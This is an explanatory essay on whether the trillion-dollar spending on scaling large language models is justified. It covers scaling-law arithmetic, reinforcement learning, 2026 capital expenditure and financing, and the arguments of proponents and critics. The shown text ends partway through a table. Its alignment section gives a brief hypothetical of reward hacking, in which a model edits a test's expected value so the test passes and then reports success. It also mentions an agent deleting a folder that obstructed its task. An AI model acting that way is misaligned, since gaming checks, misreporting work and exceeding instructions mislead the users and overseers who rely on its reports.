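# Is heavy investment in scaling current AI models justified, given their alignment and reliability problems?

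## What does it mean to scale current models, and what would justify the cost?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then train further to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Scaling these models means improving them with more computing power ("compute"), more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, while keeping the basic method. Companies now spend about a trillion dollars a year on the computing behind these models, which still confidently state falsehoods, fail unpredictably on long tasks and sometimes cheat. Researchers have measured fairly well what extra compute does to a model, but whether the spending makes sense also depends on whose interests count, which is a value judgment.

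### How developers make an LLM, and where the money goes

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers a very large body of text and code and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more likely. This is repeated for trillions of tokens. The network learns whatever helps it predict, including grammar and chemistry, without anyone programming it in. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards pretraining as the source of nearly everything else, and the many other techniques in use as mostly ways to harness what training one big predictor produces.

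The cost at this stage is mainly for chips and electricity, and developers can estimate it from the rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By this rule, its training took roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. Developers can usually afford only one run of the largest size, so choosing the wrong size is an expensive mistake.

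Data also costs money, and may be the better investment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. However, their training runs were about 60,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, and the ratio between these gains might not hold at the sizes companies pay for.

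After pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests, and training makes the choices behind successful attempts more probable. The developer needs a checker but not a worked solution. Other reinforcement learning uses human or automated judgements of quality. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists writing code and being a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant among the things this stage teaches. Reinforcement learning costs money because someone has to build the tasks and checkers, and the model has to produce huge numbers of attempts. Companies mostly keep secret how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a commenter on the forum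 LessWrong guessed that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks used nearly as much compute as pretraining for xAI's Grok 4 and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5, though this is only an outsider's estimate.

The third place to spend compute is inference, the running of a finished model. Producing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, because the program only runs the network forward and doesn't work back through it to correct the parameters. But current models often write out long working before they answer, and a model that writes 10,000 tokens of working for a 100-token answer uses about a hundred times the compute of one that answers directly. The extra compute makes answers more accurate. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an edited interview with an OpenAI researcher, contrasts two versions of GPT-5.5 and describes the one that uses more computation at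 inference as slower and more likely to be correct.

The difference between training and inference matters to investors because a company pays for a training run once and spreads the cost over every customer, but pays for inference with each request. Improvements that rely on more inference therefore have costs that grow with sales.

### The scaling law and its arithmetic

The case for spending more on pretraining rests on an empirical regularity. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to the results:

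L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text. For each token, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, and flip the sign; L is the average. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
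- E, fitted at 1.69, is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. Text is not fully predictable, and no amount of compute will reveal which of several sensible words an author happened to choose.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite network. The fitted values are A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/D^β is the penalty for having trained on finite data. Here B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, the penalties are about 0.083 for size and 0.163 for data, and the predicted loss is 1.94. Larger models and more data can reduce only the 0.25 above E.

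Now suppose the developer has ten times the compute. Operations grow with N times D, so the developer must divide the increase between a bigger network and more text. The division that minimises L gives a network 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. Both penalties then shrink at the same rate, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.154, where 0.154 is αβ/(α + β), or 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62. Ten to the power −0.154 is 0.70, so ten times the compute, divided this way, removes about 30 per cent of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 90, or some 8,000 times the original compute.

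A tenfold increase in compute would lower Chinchilla's total loss by about 4 per cent, from 1.94 to roughly 1.86. Sceptics can fairly call that a poor return for ten times the cost, but it is also fair for defenders to reply that the curve has no point at which returns stop, and that very few investments of this size come with a formula that predicts their technical results.

The formula's practical advice has held up better than its exact numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that this ratio held despite ambiguities of up to 15 per cent in the original parameter counts. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula, getting exponents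 of 0.348 and 0.366. They traced the difference from the original values to rounding and to a fitting program that had stopped too early. On the corrected values, ten times the compute removes about 34 per cent of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute, whereas the original fit implied nearly twice as much.

Extrapolation is the more serious worry, because investors are paying for models far larger than any in the 2022 experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits its own data well but predicts less accurately the further a model's compute is from the range of that data. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that the errors occur at the extremes, where a model is trained on very little or very much text for its size. They attribute the errors to the assumption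 that size and data act independently, and adding one exponent to link the two cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Companies have a commercial reason to train models at the high-data extreme. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, so developers train small models on far more text to make inference cheaper.

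These fits also reflect the data and methods of their time. A halving takes ninety times the compute if nothing else changes, but other things do change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

### What a lower loss buys

Customers pay for finished work, which is only loosely linked to a model's loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a clean linear scaling trend only 39 per cent of the time. Small changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points to work in which loss did track capability across changes of model size and design,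 as long as the pretraining data stayed the same.

Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between pretraining loss and capability, since that loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, gives figures from Kaplan's article for four OpenAI models. The capability index combines results from many tests into one number. The losses were measured on different text from Hoffmann's, so the two sets are not comparable.

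| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of text in the group but scored below o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. That share is hard to estimate more precisely because, as Epoch AI notes in *have ai capabilities accelerated*, heavier reinforcement learning, more compute at inference and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, just when progress sped up.

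"Scaling" can therefore refer to several kinds of spending, and only pretraining has a law as well tested as Hoffmann's. Even that law only predicts how loss changes with compute. It doesn't show how much revenue a lower loss would bring, and it is little help in predicting how a model behaves. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and answered far more exam questions correctly, but when Hoffmann and colleagues scored 25,000 unprompted samples from each model for toxicity, the difference was negligible.

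### Reliability and alignment

Two kinds of bad behaviour dominate the case against the spending, and they call for different remedies.

Suppose someone gives a model a list of 200 invoices and asks how many are overdue. The model answers 37, but the right number is 41. When asked again, it answers 41. The model plainly can count overdue invoices, but it isn't reliable. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does a task correctly, as distinct from whether it can do the task at all. Because the wrong answer looks exactly like the right one, the user has to check both, which reduces the savings from using the model.

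Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a function that fails a test. The model changes the expected result in the test file to match the faulty output, then correctly reports that the test passes. The model had the skill to make the repair, and it may have understood the code perfectly well. This is a failure of alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. Researchers call this form of it reward hacking, which means scoring well by cheating the measure. If reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior passes the check, and editing the check is one way to pass, then training can strengthen that behavior too.

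A more capable model should do better on the invoices. It might do better or worse on the test file, because it can repair more functions without cheating but can also find cheats that are harder to notice.

Alignment and reliability problems overlap. A model that invents a court case when it doesn't know of a real one has made a factual error, which looks like a reliability problem. But if its training gave credit for right answers and none for "I don't know", then training favoured guessing, which no lawyer using the model would want, so the fault is also one of alignment. Similarly, an agent that deletes a folder it should have left alone may have misread the instruction, or it may have understood it and deleted the folder because it was an obstacle to finishing the task. The record of its actions could be identical in both cases. A customer would call a model that cheats on one job in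 fifty unreliable, but a misaligned model can also be reliable, if it consistently pursues the wrong goal.

### Three meanings of "justified"

People who disagree about the spending are often answering different questions. An investor wants to know whether revenue, after running costs, will repay the outlay with a return that compensates for the risk. A citizen or a government might ask whether the total benefits exceed the total harms, including those to people who never bought anything. An economist would also ask whether the same money and talent would have done more good, or earned more, elsewhere (the opportunity cost).

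Investment in scaling can be good for society but bad for investors. If several companies sell near-identical models, competition may push prices down towards the cost of inference. Users would then keep most of the benefit, while shareholders would lose their money. The reverse can happen when a model's failures harm outsiders. For example, a company is paid for its coding agent even if the agent's faulty code, once in service, causes a breach that harms another company's customers.

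Opportunity cost is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a project can meet its goals even when the same money would have achieved more elsewhere. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, got 60 per cent right on a broad set of exam questions, well ahead of GPT-3's 44 per cent, so by that standard the investment had succeeded. Hoffmann and colleagues then used the same amount of training compute on Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size trained on over four times as much text. It got 67.6 per cent right and was cheaper to run. Nobody could have identified this better use of the budget from Gopher's results alone. The relevant alternative also depends on who is choosing. A pension fund compares AI shares with bonds, while a laboratory's director might compare a larger training run with work on reliability, a different kind of model, or waiting a year for cheaper chips.

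The cost in question can also be either the total investment or the next addition to it. On Hoffmann's original fit, the first tenfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of the reducible loss. The next removes 21 per cent of the starting amount and costs ten times as much, if the price of compute stays the same. Someone can therefore believe that the spending so far was a bargain and that the next round would be a mistake. The reverse is also a consistent view, if the next small gain in accuracy is what lets a customer stop checking the invoices.

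## How much is being spent, by whom and with whose money?

Estimates of spending in 2026 range from about $720 billion to more than $1 trillion, mainly because forecasters count different companies. Most measure capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers, data centres and the equipment that powers and cools them. It excludes wages, electricity and rented computing. None of the estimates separates spending on LLMs from the rest.

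### The totals

In October 2026 the market-research firm TrendForce forecast that capital expenditure by nine cloud companies would reach $957 billion in 2026, 106 per cent more than in 2025, and exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027. The nine are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

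The four largest American companies publish figures that can be used to check this. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives their forecasts and third-quarter spending, except for Microsoft's third-quarter figure, which comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Company's forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | about $220bn |
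| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210.2bn | $720–740bn |

By the end of September the four had spent over $515 billion, so they will hit their forecasts if they spend about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. Not all of it is for AI. Amazon spent $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion on its cloud division and the rest on its other businesses.

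Subtracting the four forecasts from TrendForce's total leaves $217–237 billion for Oracle and the Chinese companies. Some of that gap may come from differences in accounting. Microsoft's third-quarter spending, for example, was $45.2 billion on the measure in the table but $39.4 billion in cash (罗, *Alphabet盘后跌超9%*, 2026). In July, FactSet, a financial data company, put the big cloud companies' 2026 spending near $800 billion by including customers' prepayments and finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases), according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). The research firm Dell'Oro uses the widest measure, which covers data centres worldwide, and expects more than $1 trillion of spending in 2026, according to ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026).

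Forecasts for 2027 also depend heavily on which companies are counted. The average analyst forecast for combined spending by the four in the table is $1.04 trillion, according to research by the bank Jefferies, summarised in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) adds Oracle and SpaceX, which trains the Grok models. TrendForce leaves out SpaceX but includes the Chinese companies.

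None of these numbers deserves much confidence, because earlier forecasts for 2026 have had to be raised sharply. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast more than $520 billion for eight of the nine companies, only a year before the $957 billion estimate. Leaving out ByteDance can't explain a gap of more than $430 billion. By May 2026, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put the figure at $830 billion.

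### How much of the growth is higher prices

TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise about 92 per cent, from $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments rise almost 36 per cent. The average server would therefore cost about 41 per cent more, and price would account for slightly over half of the revenue growth. Some of the higher price pays for better machines, since newer racks hold more and faster chips, but TrendForce also points to shortages and to suppliers who want payment in advance.

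Memory is the main shortage. Contract prices for server memory rose 64 per cent in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce projected a further rise of about 270 per cent during 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). The same forecast puts memory at 47 per cent of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027.

Those shares are hard to believe. If they were right, and total spending grew by 50 per cent in 2027 as forecast in August, the companies would have to spend about 9 per cent less on everything other than memory while buying many more servers. The shares also fit badly with Alphabet's accounts, in which servers and networking equipment together made up about 65 per cent of investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter, and buildings the other 35 per cent. The contract prices are better evidence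 than the shares. TrendForce attributed about $25 billion, or 13 per cent, of Microsoft's $190 billion spending outlook in May to higher component prices.

Part of the 60 per cent rise in spending comes from a memory shortage that raised prices, so critics can't treat the whole rise as proof of ever bigger bets on larger models. But shareholders have to recover the money whether it bought more compute or just more expensive memory.

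### From profits to other people's money

Until recently the big cloud companies could pay for their data centres with the cash their businesses produced. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, while Microsoft's was $18.6 billion, 27 per cent less than a year before.

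S&P expects all six companies it follows to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and it doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. In its models, it generally assumes that in 2028 revenue will grow faster and spending will grow more slowly. If that assumption is wrong, the companies will need outside money for longer.

They can raise it in several ways, which put the risk on different people.

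Selling bonds is the simplest way to raise money. A bondholder lends to the whole company, so Alphabet would owe the money even if its AI products failed, and could repay it from search advertising. Shareholders would take the loss first. Selling new shares spreads the risk over more shareholders and creates no debt. In October Meta was seeking to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

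Leasing keeps much of the cost out of capital expenditure. Meta has agreed to put up 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and to rent the buildings once they open in 2028 and 2029. Other investors supply nearly $33 billion. In such deals, a separate company usually owns the site and borrows against the future rent, often from private credit funds, which lend investors' money without a bank in between. The tenant may also promise to cover the shortfall if the building is worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends. S&P says such guarantees and separate companies make it harder to judge how much a borrower owes.

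*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, and $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started. The purchases include electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers. Alphabet had also guaranteed $98.5 billion of obligations for other companies' data centres and power equipment. These guarantees let less creditworthy builders borrow by relying on Alphabet's credit, and they cost Alphabet nothing unless tenants stop paying. But tenants are most likely to stop paying when demand for AI is weak, and Alphabet's own data centres would probably be emptier then too.

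Companies with less cash from other businesses have less room for error. Oracle told investors in October that it would limit additional financing to $20 billion until its 2030 financial year, and that its free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of financial 2028. Its shares rose by as much as 13 per cent that day. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and still loses money, plans to borrow at least another $4 billion.

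Suppliers also finance their customers. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November, seven suppliers of chips, memory or computing bought another $26.0 billion of its shares privately: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by spring 2026 Amazon had invested around $8 billion in Anthropic, a stake then worth about $74 billion on paper, and that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade.

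Critics call these deals circular, because some of the supplier's money comes back to it as sales. This makes demand look stronger than it would be if customers had only their own money, and it means a supplier could lose its investment and its customer at the same time. However, the $26 billion is only about 3 per cent of what Anthropic has agreed to spend on computing and other purchases. Most of that spending has to be funded by Anthropic's own customers and by investors that are not its suppliers.

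### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of future commitments in a stock-market filing on 2 November 2026, mostly for computing and supporting infrastructure. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, $451.6 billion comes before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

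Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of the original $895.4 billion was in agreements that Anthropic or a supplier could still end, or that depended on conditions such as the supplier finding finance or getting permits. With some contractual exceptions, Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity. The total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under agreements with no fixed value.

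The headline value of a computing contract can be much larger than the amount the buyer is committed to paying. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. Three years at that price comes to $45 billion. But either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion.

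Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in December 2025 why the company signs such contracts before it knows what it will earn. Capacity takes years to arrange, and Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little and be unable to pay if it ordered too much. Amodei said the company plans around a forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. How safe this is depends on how accurate the forecast is, and few companies have had to forecast growth this fast.

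OpenAI's obligations are harder to establish. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, in a social-media post that didn't separate firm orders from ones the company could cancel. By February 2026 OpenAI was reportedly telling investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The two figures cover different periods and may count different things. Some of the risk has passed to suppliers such as Oracle, whose investors reportedly worry about its dependence on OpenAI.

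Adding these commitments to the cloud companies' capital expenditure would count many of the same chips twice. For example, Google's spending on chips and data centres is capital expenditure, which it hopes to recover from Anthropic's payments.

### Training, experiments and serving customers

A developer can use a chip to train a new model, run research experiments or answer customers' requests, so only some spending on chips is a bet on scaling. If customers are already waiting for capacity, a data centre can pay for itself even if the next model is no better, as long as they keep paying. A cluster built for a record training run pays off only if the resulting model is worth more than its predecessor.

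The best public breakdown of AI compute spending is old and covers only OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on inference. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models, the runs people usually picture when they talk about scaling. Most of the rest went on experiments and unreleased models. Inference has probably taken a larger share since then, because the models have many more users and use more computation per answer, but no comparable estimate for the whole industry confirms this.

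The cloud companies' accounts also don show how much of the spending is for scaling. Alphabet reported a $567.7 billion backlog of orders. If that includes Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, they make up about a fifth of it. Anthropic may use the capacity to train models, so spending that Google can fairly describe as serving a customer may support that customer's bet on scaling.

The current shortage of AI chips is real, whatever people are using them for. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply, and the company cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. CoreWeave's chief executive called the company "largely sold out through 2027". Sellers have a reason to say demand is high, but usage and prices support their claims. Oracle had 97.9 per cent of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring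 contracts at a 20 per cent premium. CoreWeave's prices for Nvidia's older Ampere and Hopper chips rose by 30 to 50 per cent in a single quarter.

The prices of older chips are particularly informative. Developers generally prefer newer chips for their largest training runs, so much of the demand for Ampere probably comes from inference and smaller jobs. If larger models disappoint, the industry is less likely to be left with useless hardware, because owners can move chips from training to serving customers or to scientific computing. However, the memory shortage has made new servers more expensive, and buyers who can't get or afford them will bid up the price of old ones. Rents could fall again when memory becomes cheaper, even if people use AI just as much.

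Being able to switch uses also protects an owner only when one use fails. If customers cut back on AI generally, every owner will be looking for other work for the same chips at the same time. Idle servers soon lose their value, and Alphabet writes off most of its servers over six years. Buildings last longer, and Alphabet writes them off over 7 to 40 years, but a company with a half-empty data centre still has to pay the loan or rent on it.

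Some spending is a bet on future customers rather than on larger models or existing demand. Meta says its Muse models are very expensive to run for now. It expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and profitable once they bring in enough revenue. Meta could meet these goals without training a larger model, and might miss them even with a much better one if too few customers will pay for it.

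### The markets in November 2026

Investors were already nervous by late October. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day after its results, its worst ever, and Amazon's fell about 7 per cent. Microsoft's rose about 4 per cent after it reported faster cloud growth and lower capital expenditure than analysts expected. Alphabet had also spent less than analysts expected, so Microsoft's rise is not clear evidence that investors were rewarding restraint. Alphabet's search business had grown more slowly than investors hoped, and some feared that AI was taking its customers.

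Lenders became more cautious too. Jefferies wrote on 5 November that spreads on corporate bonds and credit default swaps had clearly widened. A bond spread is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a safe borrower such as the US government, and a credit default swap is insurance against the borrower failing to pay. Jefferies took the rise in both as a sign of growing worry about how companies finance AI. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the bank, thought the race to spend might peak in 2026, or at least pause. Lenders' caution alone could cause this, because companies with negative cash flow need to borrow.

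Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that developers use for AI, lost more than 29 per cent of its market value, or about $1.4 trillion, between the end of October and 20 November. On 8 November its board announced an investigation into reports that a foreign-intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang, the company's founder and chief executive, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). The board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised Nvidia's secrets. Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's sales for the quarter to 25 October were 103 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the company forecast a further rise.

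The share price falls don't establish that investors had turned against scaling, because Nvidia had problems of its own. It had lost Huang, who built the company, and faced a subpoena from California's attorney general over whether advanced chips had reached China. Shares in Broadcom, another AI chip company, were up 6 per cent in November. But Nvidia's problems alone don't easily explain why shares in Dell, which builds servers, and Vertiv, which supplies equipment for data centres, fell by more than 20 per cent, or why Nebius and Iren, which rent out AI computing, fell by more than 35 per cent. Bloomberg reported that investors doubted both whether AI spending could continue at its current pace and whether Nvidia could keep financing its partners without Huang. The second doubt would hurt the smaller companies even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

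In mid-November, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold investors 980 million at $83, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (Ruwitch, 2026). The underwriting banks then used an option to buy more, which took the sale to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this before fees, plus the $26.0 billion from its suppliers. Together, these sums would cover about 20 months of its commitments at the coming year's rate, even if its customers paid nothing.

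Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives the company's value at that price as $1.3 trillion, while *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (The Irish Times, 2026) gives it as $1.5 trillion at only $83 a share. The two figures must count different numbers of shares, and the larger one probably includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue to employees and to holders of its convertible notes.

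Wider credit spreads and a record share sale can both make sense. A lender to an AI company at best gets back the loan with interest, so it cares mostly about the chance of failure. A shareholder can lose everything but also shares in the profits if the company succeeds. If investors became less certain about how AI would turn out, but didn't expect a worse result on average, lenders would charge more while shareholders could reasonably pay as much as before. The people who bought Anthropic's shares also bought a business with $17 billion of revenue in its latest quarter, and nobody can tell from the price how much they paid for that business and how much for the models it has yet to train.

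## What has scaling delivered so far?

The case for investing in future models rests partly on a lesson from the history of AI and partly on an economic claim. Critics attacked both in late 2025, shortly before a year of very fast progress, so we can now compare each side's expectations with what happened.

### The argument for scaling

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described a pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes it. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in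 Go twenty years later, once programs learned by playing against themselves. Sutton also saw it in speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should rely on search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

This pattern depends on computation getting cheaper. Researchers who design for today's computers lose out to those who design for the computers of ten years from now. That is a good reason to choose methods that can use more computation, but a weaker reason to buy as much as possible in a year when a memory shortage has pushed up the price. It is also not an argument for LLMs in particular. Sutton wanted systems that make discoveries themselves rather than contain what people have already discovered, and an LLM starts by learning from what people have written.

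OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". He added that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of each equal gain in intelligence rises faster than exponentially. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

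If intelligence grows with the logarithm of spending, each equal gain costs a fixed multiple of the one before, say ten times as much. Whether the next gain is worth buying depends on how much it multiplies the value the model creates. For example, if a first model costs $1 billion and creates $5 billion of value, the next would cost $10 billion.

| Cost of the model | Value if each step multiplies it by 5 | Value if each step multiplies it by 12 |
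|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $5bn | $5bn |
| $10bn | $25bn | $60bn |
| $100bn | $125bn | $720bn |
| $1,000bn | $625bn | $8,640bn |

Value grows exponentially in both columns, but in the first column the trillion-dollar model loses $375 billion. Each step costs ten times as much as the last, so value has to grow at least tenfold per step to keep up. Under Altman's "super-exponential" growth, the multiple itself keeps rising, so it would eventually pass ten, though perhaps only after investors had run out of money. Better methods or cheaper chips would reduce the growth required by lowering the cost of each step.

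The economic case therefore depends on the claim about value, and Altman gives no figures for it. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, so they can't provide those figures. Altman also compares AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people hardly think about transistor companies. If AI followed that pattern, users would benefit more than shareholders.

### The argument against

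In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that scaling would reach diminishing returns, and that larger models would continue to state falsehoods, reason badly and fail on unfamiliar problems. In *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, published in November 2025, he argues that he was right. He writes that companies kept building larger LLMs, and that each brought measurable but shrinking improvements without fixing the basic faults. His back-of-the-envelope estimate of the cost is about a trillion dollars. He also lists Sutton among the researchers who no longer think scaling alone will be enough.

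Marcus was responding to an interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start a rival, Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever said that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. His main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people," meaning that they need far more examples to learn something and that what they learn carries over less well to new situations. Marcus took Sutskever to be saying that scaling was flattening out. But Sutskever wrote a few days later that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. This claim is milder than Marcus's, and scaling could still be very profitable if it is true.

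In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker makes a different objection, that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she had already asked whether bigger is always better. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, cites two of her examples. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. Hooker finds the same trend across two years of entries to a public leaderboard.

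Those comparisons make scale look less important than it is. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, Falcon took about five times as much compute to train, although it has over 22 times as many parameters. A better model for a fifth of the compute is still a large improvement, but Llama-3 8B is also newer, so the comparison measures progress in methods and data. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 at the same time, and it beat the 8-billion one. Hooker's evidence shows that a large model can lose its lead quickly, but not that a company would do better by training a small model now instead of a large one.

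Many researchers shared the critics' doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics, for a panel report published in March 2025. In the survey, 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is little help to an investor, because a model can repay its cost without being generally intelligent, and the respondents answered before any of the results of 2026.

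Predictions about general intelligence are also hard to check. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak hypothesis, that error falls predictably as compute grows, from a strong one, that new abilities emerge as compute grows. Evidence could refute the weak hypothesis, but they argue that it can't refute the strong one because nobody states in advance which abilities will appear or when. The strong hypothesis matters more commercially because customers pay for abilities.

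### Pretraining stalled, then sped up

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Some of the values appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

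| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
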